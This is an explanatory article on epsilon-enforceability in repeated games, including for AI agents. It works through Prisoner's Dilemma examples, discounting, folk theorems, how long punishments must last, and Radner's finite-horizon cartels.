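# Epsilon-enforceability: cooperation between AI agents when defecting may pay a little

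## What it means to enforce cooperation up to a small gain

When agents deal with one another repeatedly, each can usually make a quick profit by breaking a cooperative arrangement, and the others can punish it by withholding cooperation later. The arrangement is exactly enforceable if the threat of punishment makes every breach unprofitable. It is epsilon-enforceable if no breach can gain an agent more than a small amount, ε, after accounting for the punishment.

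The idea comes from the theory of repeated games, which economists have long used to study cartels and other lasting relationships, and which also applies when the parties are programs. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché ask how actors with competing goals should design the learning agents that will act for them. They propose agents that maximise a measure of total welfare and punish a counterpart when they detect a deviation.

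### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, with 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game changes the problem because a player can base its choice on what has happened so far. A strategy in a repeated game specifies, for every possible history of play, the player's next action or the probability of each action.

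To compare strategies, a player has to add up payoffs over many rounds. The standard method gives the first round a weight of 1, the second δ, the third δ², and so on, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. δ can represent how patient a player is or, as in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025), the probability that another round will follow. Multiplying the weighted sum by 1 − δ turns it into an average payoff per round. For example, a player who gets 3 in every round has a weighted sum of 3/(1 − δ) and an average payoff of 3.

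The other players can punish a player only down to its minmax payoff, the lowest average payoff they can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, since a player facing permanent defection can always defect too. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until it detects a deviation, then punishes for a time or forever. The harshest version, grim trigger, answers one defection with permanent defection. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's move from the previous round. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the same four payoffs and finds that two grim-trigger players have no reason to defect once δ reaches 1/2. The threshold for tit-for-tat is 2/3, because it punishes a single defection for only one round.

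The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show that if players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than its minmax payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The proof has everyone keep to the behaviour that yields the chosen payoffs. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff for ever, so it loses more than it gained by departing.

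Such a threat may not be credible, since punishing can also hurt the punishers. Fudenberg and Maskin also prove a stronger version for subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must remain an equilibrium after every history, including those in which someone has deviated. With two players, both switch to minmax play for a set number of rounds and then return to cooperating. With more players, the proof needs a further condition on the payoffs so that players who carried out the punishment can be rewarded. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by being the only one to stop punishing.

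The theorem allows many outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these include the payoff pair (3, 3), but also lopsided pairs such as (4.3, 1.01). Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing from being told that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game. The useful question is whether a particular cooperative outcome can hold with a given punishment and a given degree of patience.

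### Exact enforcement and enforcement within ε

Take a repeated game, a discount factor and a target, meaning the cooperative behaviour that the agents are meant to keep to. The target gives player i an average payoff of vᵢ. A punishment rule lays down how the agents act after any history in which someone has departed from the target. Target and rule together give each player a prescribed strategy σᵢ. Now let player i alone switch to some other strategy τᵢ. Its deviation gain is

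Gᵢ(τᵢ) = Uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − vᵢ

where Uᵢ is player i's average payoff and σ₋ᵢ stands for the prescribed strategies of everyone else. The first term covers the whole course of play after the switch, so the gain is net of punishment.

The target is exactly enforceable if some punishment rule makes Gᵢ(τᵢ) ≤ 0 for every player i and every permitted deviation τᵢ. It is ε-enforceable if some punishment rule makes Gᵢ(τᵢ) ≤ ε for all such i and τᵢ. Setting the tolerance ε to zero gives the exact criterion.

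At δ = 0.4, by Garrido-Merchán's figures, cooperating for ever yields a discounted sum of 5.0, while defecting against grim trigger yields 5.667. Defecting therefore gains 0.667 in total, or 0.4 per round on average. No other rule can reduce this gain, because a defector gets 5 before anyone can react and can secure 1 in every later round by continuing to defect. For players this impatient, mutual cooperation is not exactly enforceable, and 0.4 is the smallest tolerance at which it is enforceable. With a tolerance of ε = 2, mutual cooperation is enforceable without any punishment, because a player who defects for ever against an opponent who never punishes averages 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.

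"Epsilon-enforceability" is a working name, not an established term. The literature mostly uses ε-equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own. Enforceability is a property of the target, which is ε-enforceable if there is a punishment rule under which deviating gains a player at most ε. If every deviation by a single player counts, a target is ε-enforceable exactly when some ε-equilibrium produces it.

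Garrido-Merchán points out that an ε-equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium, in both strategies and payoffs, even when ε is small. A target that is enforceable with a small tolerance may therefore have no exactly enforceable target near it. The symbol ε also has a different meaning in some versions of the folk theorem, including one that Fudenberg and Maskin give for players without a shared randomising device. There it measures how closely the equilibrium payoffs approximate the desired ones, rather than how much a player could still gain by deviating.

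### Scale, timing and permitted deviations

The definition above measures the gain as an average payoff per round, from the start of the game, over all permitted deviations. Each of these three choices can affect whether a target counts as epsilon-enforceable.

The tolerance can also be set on the discounted sum of payoffs instead of the per-round average. A tolerance of E in the sum corresponds to ε = (1 − δ)E in the average. A single unpunished defection against a cooperator gains 2 in total, which averages to 1 per round when δ = 0.5 but only 0.02 when δ = 0.99. Any one-off gain shrinks towards zero in the average as δ approaches 1, so very patient players satisfy a fixed ε almost regardless of how they punish a single breach.

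Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, consider both scales for games with a finite number of rounds. A player may be close to its best response on average and still forgo a large total over a long game, so they define a second criterion, the "Ω-satisficing" equilibrium, which limits the discounted total that a player forgoes. But an amount that is small relative to the whole game's payoff may be large relative to the payoff that remains near the end, so their first folk theorem for approximate equilibria requires strategies to meet both criteria. For infinitely repeated games, the conversion between the two scales is exact, and a value of ε means little without the δ that goes with it.

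Whether a gain from deviating counts as small depends on when it is valued, because discounting shrinks gains in the distant future. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, distinguish two criteria. Suppose a player could gain g, valued at the moment of deviating, after t rounds. The ex ante criterion discounts the gain back to the start of the game and requires δᵗg ≤ ε. The contemporaneous criterion requires g ≤ ε. Since δᵗ is never more than 1, strategies that meet the contemporaneous criterion always meet the ex ante one. Strategies that meet only the ex ante criterion can leave a player with a large gain from deviating late in the game.

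Suppose two grim-trigger players with δ = 0.9 play exactly 51 rounds. The best deviation is to defect in the last round, when no punishment can follow, and it gains 2. Discounted to the first round, that gain is about 0.01. An ex ante tolerance of 0.02 in total payoff therefore permits cooperation, although each player can still gain 2 by defecting when the last round arrives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Mailath and colleagues use, a defection gains 1, and permanent defection is the only outcome that meets the contemporaneous criterion for any tolerance below 1. Roy Radner's ε-equilibria of 1980, the starting point of this literature, used the ex ante criterion. The contemporaneous test is more informative for agents that can reconsider as they go along, since a promise that was nearly optimal at the outset does not bind an agent that recalculates later.

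Both criteria apply after every history, so a player who is supposed to punish another must not gain more than ε by refusing. A weaker definition would limit only the gain measured from the start of play, so players might not carry out the punishments they threaten.

The tolerance needed depends just as much on which deviations are permitted. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6, cooperating for ever is worth 7.5 in total. If the only permitted deviation is permanent defection, which earns 6.5, tit-for-tat needs no tolerance. If the deviator may also defect at random with the same probability in every round, the best probability is one in six. This gains about 0.04 in total, so tit-for-tat needs a tolerance of 0.017 per round. If every deviation is permitted, the best is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Garrido-Merchán puts its worth at 7.8125, a gain of 0.3125 in total, which raises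 the tolerance needed to 0.125 per round.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to randomise in a certain way and see only each other's realised actions, so they must infer deviations statistically. One of its two punishment schemes covers only stationary deviations, in which the deviator's probabilities stay the same from round to round. The other covers arbitrary deviations but does not guarantee a limit on false alarms (punishments that start although everyone kept to the target) over the whole game. The paper's definitions also narrow the criterion by letting players disregard histories whose probability is vanishingly small. When the players' strategies are themselves learning algorithms, as in a learning equilibrium, a player deviates by deploying a different algorithm.

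With a tolerance, it is also no longer enough to check single deviations. In the exact case, if no player can gain by deviating once, after any history, and then returning to its prescribed strategy, then no sequence of deviations is profitable either. With a tolerance, small gains can add up. If each single deviation gains at most e in total payoff, measured from the round in which it happens, a player who deviates in every round may gain as much as e + δe + δ²e + … = e/(1 − δ), which is 100e at δ = 0.99. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) gives a bound of the same form for a computation that divides the space of payoffs into small cubes. With cubes of side l, the gain from deviating is at most 2l/(1 − δ), so keeping the same bound requires smaller cubes when the players are more patient.

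### Other meanings of "enforceable"

Game theory already uses the word "enforceable" in several ways. In the textbook sense, given in the course slides *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games* by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, a combination of payoffs is enforceable if every player receives at least its minmax payoff. This definition involves only payoffs, with no discount factor or punishment rule. The folk theorem links it to equilibrium. As Osborne (2018) states the theorem in the lecture notes *ECO2030*, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has enforceable payoffs, and every strictly enforceable combination is close to the payoffs of some equilibrium.

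Payoffs can be enforceable in this sense even when no player is enforcing them. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) ran eleven algorithms against one another in a large set of two-player games. They counted how often each algorithm received at least the payoff it could guarantee itself, which in two-player games equals the minmax payoff. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, fell short in only 1.8% of its runs. The researchers note that none of the algorithms had a mechanism for punishing deviations. Two players who defect in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma also get enforceable payoffs by this definition, 1 each.

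"Enforce" is also used in a different sense, for what one player can impose alone. A player with a "zero-determinant" strategy can fix a linear relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. For example, it can make its own surplus over the mutual-defection payoff three times as large as the opponent's. Dimou and McAvoy characterise all the relations that a player can enforce this way when the future is discounted, and show that strategies that depend only on the previous round are enough to enforce them all. This definition does not depend on the opponent's incentives, so the relation holds even if the opponent acts against its own interest. An ε-enforceable target, by contrast, fails if a player chooses to deviate at a loss, because the punishment rule only limits what the deviator can gain.

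The sense of "enforceable" closest to the one used here goes back to Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. In *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024), a combination of payoffs is enforceable relative to a set of possible future payoffs if promises drawn from that set can leave no player with a better action today. The promises may depend on what the players publicly observe. This is exact enforcement, applied one round at a time.

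### Reasons to accept a tolerance

One reason to tolerate a small gain from defecting is that finding a best response takes effort, and a player may reasonably stop when it is close. Radner (1980) assumes this in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, where firms are satisfied to get near their optimal responses. Another reason is that nobody knows the payoffs of a real interaction exactly. Mailath and colleagues show that any subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ from the modelled ones by at most ε/2 passes their contemporaneous test with tolerance ε, so insisting on zero tolerance would rule out arrangements that may be exactly stable in the real game. A third reason is noisy observation. As Garrido-Merchán notes, a punishment rule that relies on noisy signals must sometimes punish an innocent partner. This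 is also the main argument for the fourth reason, keeping punishment mild. Each round of mutual defection leaves each player 2 worse off than cooperation, and under grim trigger one false alarm ends cooperation for good, whereas a rule that may leave a deviator a small gain can punish for less time. The four reasons do not protect an arrangement equally well. Where optimising is hard or payoffs are uncertain, a would-be deviator may never find the gain, but a gain left open to keep punishment mild is available to any agent capable of finding it.

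## How much punishment a tolerated gain saves

Tolerating a small gain from deviating allows milder punishment. How much milder depends on the payoffs, the players' patience and whether a deviator can deviate again. The calculation is simplest under perfect monitoring, when every player sees every action and can respond in the next round. If detection takes longer, a deviator gains more before the punishment starts. Capitaine and colleagues address this problem with statistical tests.

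### The classical punishments

Economists worked out the main forms of punishment in the 1970s and 1980s. In the simplest, which goes back to James Friedman, all players respond to any deviation by switching permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game. If the players are patient enough, this threat sustains any target that gives everyone more than that equilibrium does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Friedman's punishment is grim trigger.

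Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, studied players who do not discount the future. As Fudenberg and Maskin describe their strategies, the other players hold a deviator to its minmax payoff only long enough to wipe out its gain, then return to the target. A player who refuses to take part in the punishment is punished next, and so on through any number of levels.

With discounting, this escalation can break down. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a game in which a player gains 1 by deviating, while the player who punishes it gets −2 in every round of the punishment. The punisher will go through with it only under threat of a longer punishment, and that threat must be backed by a still longer one. But rounds in the distant future count for little, so a very long punishment is not much harsher than a long one. Each level requires more patience than the one before,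 and no discount factor below 1 is high enough for all of them.

Abreu (1988) showed in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that players who discount do not need the escalation. Any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies can sustain can also be sustained with one fixed punishment for each player, however that player deviated. A player who resists its punishment faces the same punishment again from the start. This result shows what players can enforce by threatening each deviator with the worst credible punishment, but not how much milder the punishment could be and still be enough.

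### Deterring a single deviation

Let g be what a player gains in the round in which it deviates, and ℓ what it loses in each punished round compared with the target. The punishment lasts K rounds, after which everyone returns to the target. Valued at the moment of the deviation, the first punished round costs the deviator δℓ, the second δ²ℓ, and so on. A single deviation therefore stays within a total tolerance of E if

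g − ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δᴷ) ≤ E

The discounted loss from the punishment must be at least g − E, so raising the tolerance E lowers the required loss by the same amount. The players can then punish for fewer rounds or impose a smaller loss in each round.

Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 answer a defection with K rounds of mutual defection. The deviator first gains g = 2, by getting 5 instead of 3, and then loses ℓ = 2 in each punished round, by getting 1 instead of 3. At δ = 0.9, one punished round reduces the gain by 1.8, to 0.2. A second round subtracts another 1.62, which leaves a net loss of 1.42. Exact deterrence therefore takes two rounds, while one round is enough for a single deviation if E is at least 0.2.

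One round of punishment is too little for exact deterrence, however patient the agents are. The punished round comes after the defection, so the loss is 2δ, which is less than 2 for any δ below 1. With two rounds the loss is 2δ + 2δ², which exceeds 2 once δ is above about 0.62. In general, as δ approaches 1, exact deterrence requires K greater than g/ℓ. Fudenberg and Maskin use essentially this rule to choose the length of punishment in their proof for three or more players.

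### Repeated offences

A deviator who gained 0.2 the first time has every reason to do it again. Once the punished round is over and cooperation resumes, it can defect a second time, accept another round of punishment, and continue in this way for ever. Each cycle lasts K + 1 rounds, so each offence is worth δᴷ⁺¹ times as much as the one before, and the total gain is

[g − ℓ(δ + … + δᴷ)] / (1 − δᴷ⁺¹)

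With one punished round at δ = 0.9, this comes to 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. The average per round is 0.105, compared with 0.02 for a single offence, so the arrangement needs about five times the tolerance that a single offence would require.

Tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6 provides a check on the formula. A player who defects once and then cooperates while its opponent retaliates gets 0 in the retaliation round instead of 3. Here g is 2, ℓ is 3 and K is 1. The first offence gains 2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2, and repeating it gains 0.2/0.64 = 0.3125, which is the figure that follows from Garrido-Merchán's calculation. Garrido-Merchán also reaches it by treating the best reply to tit-for-tat as a one-player decision problem with two states, one for each move the opponent may make next. The same method finds the best deviation from any fixed punishment rule with finite memory.

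Patience discourages repeated offences less than single ones. When the punishment is one round of mutual defection, a single offence gains 2 − 2δ in total, which falls to 0 as δ approaches 1. Repeated offences gain 2/(1 + δ) in total, which never falls below 1. The repeat offender's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1, which average to the cooperative payoff of 3, but it still gains because it gets each 5 before the 1.

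The tolerance limits how much a player can gain by deviating, but not how much the deviation can harm others. While the offender alternates between 5 and 1, its partner alternates between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, the partner averages 0.47 per round instead of 3. This punishment rule would be allowed under a tolerance of 0.11, yet an offender who pursued its gain of 0.105 would lower its partner's average payoff by more than 2.5 per round.

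### Why checking single deviations is enough only in the exact case

In exact equilibrium, nobody has to search through such patterns, because if no single deviation is profitable, no combination of deviations is either. Dall'Ara proves this in two steps in teaching notes on repeated games. Suppose a plan with infinitely many deviations were profitable. Because of discounting, rounds far enough in the future are worth almost nothing, so a plan that follows the first one for long enough and then returns to the prescribed strategy must also be profitable. This second plan has only finitely many deviations. The last one is a single deviation when viewed from the round in which it happens, so the player loses nothing by dropping it. The same is then true of the one before it, and so on until none remain. A plan without deviations gains nothing, so the original plan cannot have been profitable.

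With a tolerance, the argument fails at the step where the player drops a deviation, because the player may give up a small gain each time. In the example above, a single offence gains e = 0.2, and the general bound on the accumulated gains, e/(1 − δ), is 2. The actual total is about half that, because the player is punished every second round and cannot offend in those rounds.

To find the tolerance that a punishment rule needs, one can work with averages over a whole cycle. The offender must not average more than ε above its target payoff. In the round of the offence it gets g − ε more than this ceiling, and in each punished round it gets ℓ + ε less. Repeated offences therefore stay within the tolerance if

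δ + δ² + … + δᴷ ≥ (g − ε)/(ℓ + ε)

The left side is the discounted number of punished rounds. With g = ℓ = 2, it has to reach 1 for exact deterrence and about 0.905 for a tolerance of 0.1. One punished round at δ = 0.9 contributes 0.9, which is just short of even the lower threshold.

Because small gains build up, software that computes equilibria also takes longer when the tolerance is tight. In a test on a two-player coordination game, the algorithm in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* took 15 seconds with ε = 0.5 and 1,750 seconds with ε = 0.025.

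### Permanent punishment and the patience it requires

Under grim trigger the offence cannot be repeated, because cooperation never resumes. A defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ. Cooperating gives 3. The deviation gain is within ε if

5(1 − δ) + δ − 3 ≤ ε

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (5 − 3 − ε)/(5 − 1)

The threshold for δ is 0.5 with no tolerance and 0.475 with ε = 0.1. If δ is the probability of another round, the exact criterion requires an expected length of 2 rounds and the looser one about 1.9. In other games, the highest payoff from a one-round deviation replaces 5, the target payoff replaces 3, and the payoff under punishment replaces 1.

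The tolerance lowers the patience required only slightly, because it is small compared with the temptation. The threshold falls by the fraction ε/g, here 0.1/2, or 5%. No other punishment can lower it further in this game, since grim trigger is already the harshest available.

If the discount factor stays fixed, a very small tolerance doesn't allow anything new compared with exact enforcement. Mailath and colleagues consider sequences of ex ante perfect ε-equilibria in which the tolerance shrinks to zero. If players discount and payoffs are bounded, such a sequence can converge only to an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium.

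The same ε removes a larger share of the required punishment when players are patient, because it adds up to a larger total. At δ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 per round amounts to E = 1, half of what a defector gains in the first round. A permanent punishment must then reduce the defector's payoff by 0.11 per round, compared with 0.22 for exact deterrence. But players could easily impose the full 0.22, since mutual defection reduces the payoff by 2 per round.

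### Punishment in whole rounds

The saving can look much larger when players count rounds. The table gives, for the example, the shortest punishment by mutual defection that deters both single and repeated offences.

| δ | Rounds for exact deterrence | Rounds with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.475 | impossible | permanent |
| 0.5 | permanent | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 |

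At δ = 0.5, the tolerance replaces a permanent punishment with one of four rounds. This weakens deterrence only slightly, because the deviator discounts later rounds heavily. Punishment from the fifth round onwards would lower its payoff by only 0.125 in total, valued at the time of the offence, though exact deterrence at the threshold needs all of that loss. The shorter punishment is much better for players who might trigger it by mistake, since they return to cooperation after four rounds.

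At higher discount factors, the saving comes mostly from rounding, because players can only punish for whole rounds. With δ = 0.9, exact deterrence requires a loss of 2, but one round of punishment imposes a loss of 1.8 and two rounds impose 3.42. If the tolerance covers the 0.2 shortfall and its repetition when a player defects again, one round is enough.

The players can get nearly the same saving without any tolerance if they share a random device, which Fudenberg and Maskin assume in their main results, as do Benoît and Krishna. If the players add the second punished round only one time in eight, the expected extra loss is 1.62/8, or just over 0.2, so the deviator no longer gains anything. The average punishment then lasts 1.125 rounds, so a tolerance could save at most another eighth of a round.

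A harsher punishment round is another substitute. Suppose a defector must cooperate for one round while the other player defects. It then gets 0 instead of 3, a loss worth 2.7 at δ = 0.9, which is more than its gain of 2 from defecting. The defector could gain 1 by defecting in the punishment round too, but if the punishment then restarts, as Abreu proposes, it loses 2.7 because cooperation resumes a round later. This punishment leaves no gain from defecting whenever δ is at least 2/3. The players also lose less in total, since together they get 5 in the punished round, compared with 2 under mutual defection and 6 under cooperation. The drawback is that the injured player does better during the punishment than under cooperation, so it would profit from a false accusation, although it cannot make one under perfect monitoring.

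By designing the punishment better, the players in this game could save most of what a small tolerance saves. The tolerance is most useful when they cannot fine-tune the punishment, for example because they have no shared random device or can only choose between cooperating and defecting together.

### The lowest payoff a target can give

However severe the punishment, some targets remain out of reach. A player who replies to the others as well as it can always gets at least its minmax payoff, wᵢ. If the target gives the player vᵢ, its best deviation gains at least wᵢ − vᵢ, even if the others punish as hard as they can. An ε-enforceable target must therefore satisfy

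vᵢ ≥ wᵢ − ε

With ε = 0, this is the familiar rule that no equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff. A tolerance of ε lowers that bound by ε.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minmax payoff is 1, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows targets that give a player as little as 0.9. This makes slightly more lopsided arrangements possible. If one player always cooperates and the other defects most of the time, the second can average at most 4.33 while the first gets 1, or 4.40 if the first gets only 0.9. The first player could then get more by defecting in every round, and no threat from the other player gives it a reason not to. It will accept 0.9 only if it overlooks the gain or considers it not worth pursuing.

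A target must meet this bound, but enforcing it also requires enough patience and a suitable punishment. The usual folk theorem covers only payoffs strictly above the minmax, and even a tiny tolerance extends it to payoffs equal to the minmax. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) note in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* that they can replace "more than" the minmax payoff with "at least" because they look for ε-equilibria.

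With three or more players, punishers can sometimes lower the floor on a deviator's payoff by randomising together in a way the deviator cannot predict. Halpern and colleagues show how programs with limited computing power can do this without a private channel. After a deviation, the punishers use their moves in the game to exchange a secret random seed under public-key encryption, which lets them communicate secretly even though everyone can see their messages. They then use the seed to coordinate their punishment. The construction considers only deviations that a program can compute in a reasonable time, since a player with unlimited computing power could break the encryption.

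### Punishing no more than necessary

If monitoring is perfect and nobody ever deviates, the players never carry out a punishment, so its length doesn't affect their payoffs. The argument for limiting punishment depends on punishments sometimes happening, because someone deviates by mistake, miscalculates or tests the others' resolve. In the example at δ = 0.9, one round of mutual defection reduces each player's payoff by 2, valued at the start of the punishment. Two rounds reduce it by 3.8, and permanent defection by 20. Players who kept to the target lose as much as the one who deviated.

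Clifton and Riché argue in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* that artificial agents should punish just severely enough to deter. They choose punishments of limited length, although a grim trigger would also have given them an equilibrium. This makes their construction harder, because the agents have to learn to punish accurately enough within a limited time. Their equilibrium is exact in the long-run average, so limiting punishment this way does not depend on a tolerance. A tolerance would also let agents punish slightly less than full deterrence requires, but that invites repeated offences.

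Restraint also makes threats more credible, since a long punishment may hurt the punisher too. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* gives an example. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. If both defect, the first player gets 0 and the second gets −2. Suppose the first player has defected and grim trigger now requires both to defect forever. The second player would get −2 per round by punishing and −1 by cooperating, so the threat is credible only with a tolerance of at least 1 per round. A player gains the same amount in the round when it first defects from mutual cooperation.

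A short punishment solves the problem without any tolerance. At δ = 0.9, one round of mutual defection lowers the first player's payoff by 1.8, more than the 1 it gained by defecting. The second player gets −2 for that round, and then cooperation resumes. If it refuses, the punishment starts again, so it does better to accept. By the same reasoning, it would accept a punishment of at most 13 rounds. A tolerance of 0.1 raises that limit to 14.

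The floor on payoffs limits how long a punishment can last. If the criterion applies after every history, each player, offender or punisher, must also expect at least its minmax payoff minus ε at the start of a punishment. In this game the second player's minmax payoff is −1, and a punishment of more than 13 rounds would leave it with less than that on average. A small tolerance therefore does little to make a punishment credible when it lowers the punisher's own payoff. If deterrence required more rounds than the punisher would accept, the players would have to find a different punishment or a less ambitious target.

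Sometimes no better punishment exists. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players always receive identical payoffs. Two of them can hold the third to 0, but only by getting 0 themselves, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average. Benoît and Krishna explain that when two players' interests coincide, neither is willing to seriously harm the other.

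Halpern and colleagues also shorten the punishment to make it credible, and their encryption then needs a further safeguard. Once a punisher has published an encryption key, some program always happens to contain the matching secret, and a player using that program could escape the full punishment. The programs therefore replace their keys before anyone could gain much from knowing one. A player can still gain by deviating this way, but by no more than ε.

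## From 1980: cooperation in games with a known last round

Punishment works only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out. When everyone knows which round is the last, no one can be punished for defecting in it, so players who maximize their payoffs exactly will defect. Because they expect this, they also defect in all the earlier rounds. Radner introduced ε-equilibrium into repeated games to deal with this problem.

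### Backward induction

Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 exactly 20 times. In round 20, both defect because no later round remains in which to reward cooperation or punish defection. Both can foresee this in round 19, so they know their choices there won't change what happens in round 20, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 18, and so on back to round 1. This argument, called backward induction, leaves defection in every round as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game.

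Cooperation fails even if players can make threats that are not credible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that in every Nash equilibrium of the finite game, both players defect in every round. In the last round in which a player might still cooperate, it would gain at least 1 by defecting. It would lose nothing afterwards, because mutual defection already gives it 1 per round and no punishment can give it less.

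The argument works only if the number of rounds is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. The same paper shows that a very small departure from this assumption is enough to permit cooperation. The argument also requires that each player have only one equilibrium payoff in the single round. Benoît and Krishna explain that if each player has a better and a worse equilibrium, the players can end the game with the better one as a reward or the worse one as a punishment, and a folk theorem holds for long finite games.

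Cooperation can also unravel in an infinite game. Benoît and Krishna describe a Prisoner's Dilemma that never ends, but in which the discount factor falls over time towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. Far enough into this game, a defector loses only about 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 if cooperation ends. If a lone defector gets 5, its gain of 3 is too large to deter, so cooperation fails in the distant rounds and then in all the earlier ones. If a lone defector gets 4, the loss is always slightly more than its gain of 2, and the players can sustain any outcome above their minmax payoffs, provided the discount factor falls slowly enough.

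Human players do not follow backward induction closely. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new one and found that the parameters of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at first. If players followed backward induction exactly, the parameters would have no such effect. A willingness to forgo small gains from defecting would explain it, but so would doubts about the other player's reasoning.

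### Radner's firms

In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, Radner studied firms that sell the same product for a fixed number of periods. In each period, every firm chooses its output after seeing what all the firms produced in earlier periods, and the price depends on total output. The firms earn the most in total when they restrict output, as a cartel does. But each firm could earn more by producing more while the others restrict their output, and no outside authority enforces an agreement.

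Radner assumes that each firm accepts a payoff within ε of what its best response would earn. If the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given duration. If the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, all ε-equilibria are close to the competitive outcome, in which firms act as if they had no influence on the price. Vienneau (2013), in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*, points out that the textbook account of competition also relies on approximate optimising, since each firm ignores the small effect its own output has on the price.

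A simple case shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose, as in the comparison Vienneau describes, that consumers increase in proportion to firms, so that the price depends on average output per firm. Suppose also that the price falls linearly as average output rises, and that production costs nothing. With n firms, a firm that breaks the cartel in the last period gains (n − 1)²/(4n) times its cartel profit. That is one eighth of the profit with two firms, about twice the profit with ten, and more than 24 times with a hundred. The gain grows because each firm in a larger market has less effect on the price. With a hundred firms, the best deviation is to produce about 50 times the cartel output, which only halves the price. If the firms tolerate a gain that averages 1% of cartel profit per period, a cartel of two can last to the end of an industry that runs for at least 13 periods. Ten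 firms need 203 periods, and a hundred need 2,451.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives the same result with simpler numbers. Suppose two grim-trigger players do not discount the future. A player who defects only in the last round gains 2. A player who starts defecting one round earlier gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in the last, and one who starts before that loses more than it gains. The most a player can gain by deviating is therefore 2 in total, or 2/T per round over T rounds. A tolerance of 0.1 permits cooperation in every round once T reaches 20, and a tolerance of 0.01 does so once T reaches 200.

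The tolerance does not determine how long the players will cooperate. If they plan to cooperate for the first 10 of the 20 rounds and defect in the rest, the best deviation is to defect in round 10, which again gains 2. Cooperating for any number of rounds from 0 to 20 is therefore an ε-equilibrium. Radner's first result implies the same for cartels.

### The gain when the last round arrives

A player who reaches round 20 can still get 5 instead of 3 by defecting, even if that gain is small when averaged over all 20 rounds. The contemporaneous criterion of Mailath and colleagues values the gain at the moment of defection, so backward induction works again. Defecting beats cooperating by at least 1 in any single round. With a tolerance below 1, players who do not randomise must therefore defect in round 20, then in round 19, and so on back to the start.

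Radner also considered measuring the gain from the moment of decision, as Mailath and colleagues point out, but he averaged it over the remaining rounds. With a tolerance of 0.1, a gain of 2 is then acceptable as long as at least 20 rounds remain, including the current one. The players could cooperate until 19 rounds are left and defect from then on. They would cooperate in 981 rounds of a 1,000-round game, but only in the first round of a 20-round game.

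In a finite game with finitely many actions, the ex ante and contemporaneous criteria agree on pure strategies (those without randomising) once the tolerance is small enough, because both then allow only exact equilibria. In an infinite game they can disagree however small the tolerance is. Mailath and colleagues give the example of a surplus that grows each round by as much as the players discount it, so its value discounted to the start of the game is always 1. Each round, each player says "take" or "pass". A player who takes alone gets half the surplus and the other gets nothing. If both take, each gets half the surplus minus 1/2. The game ends as soon as either player takes.

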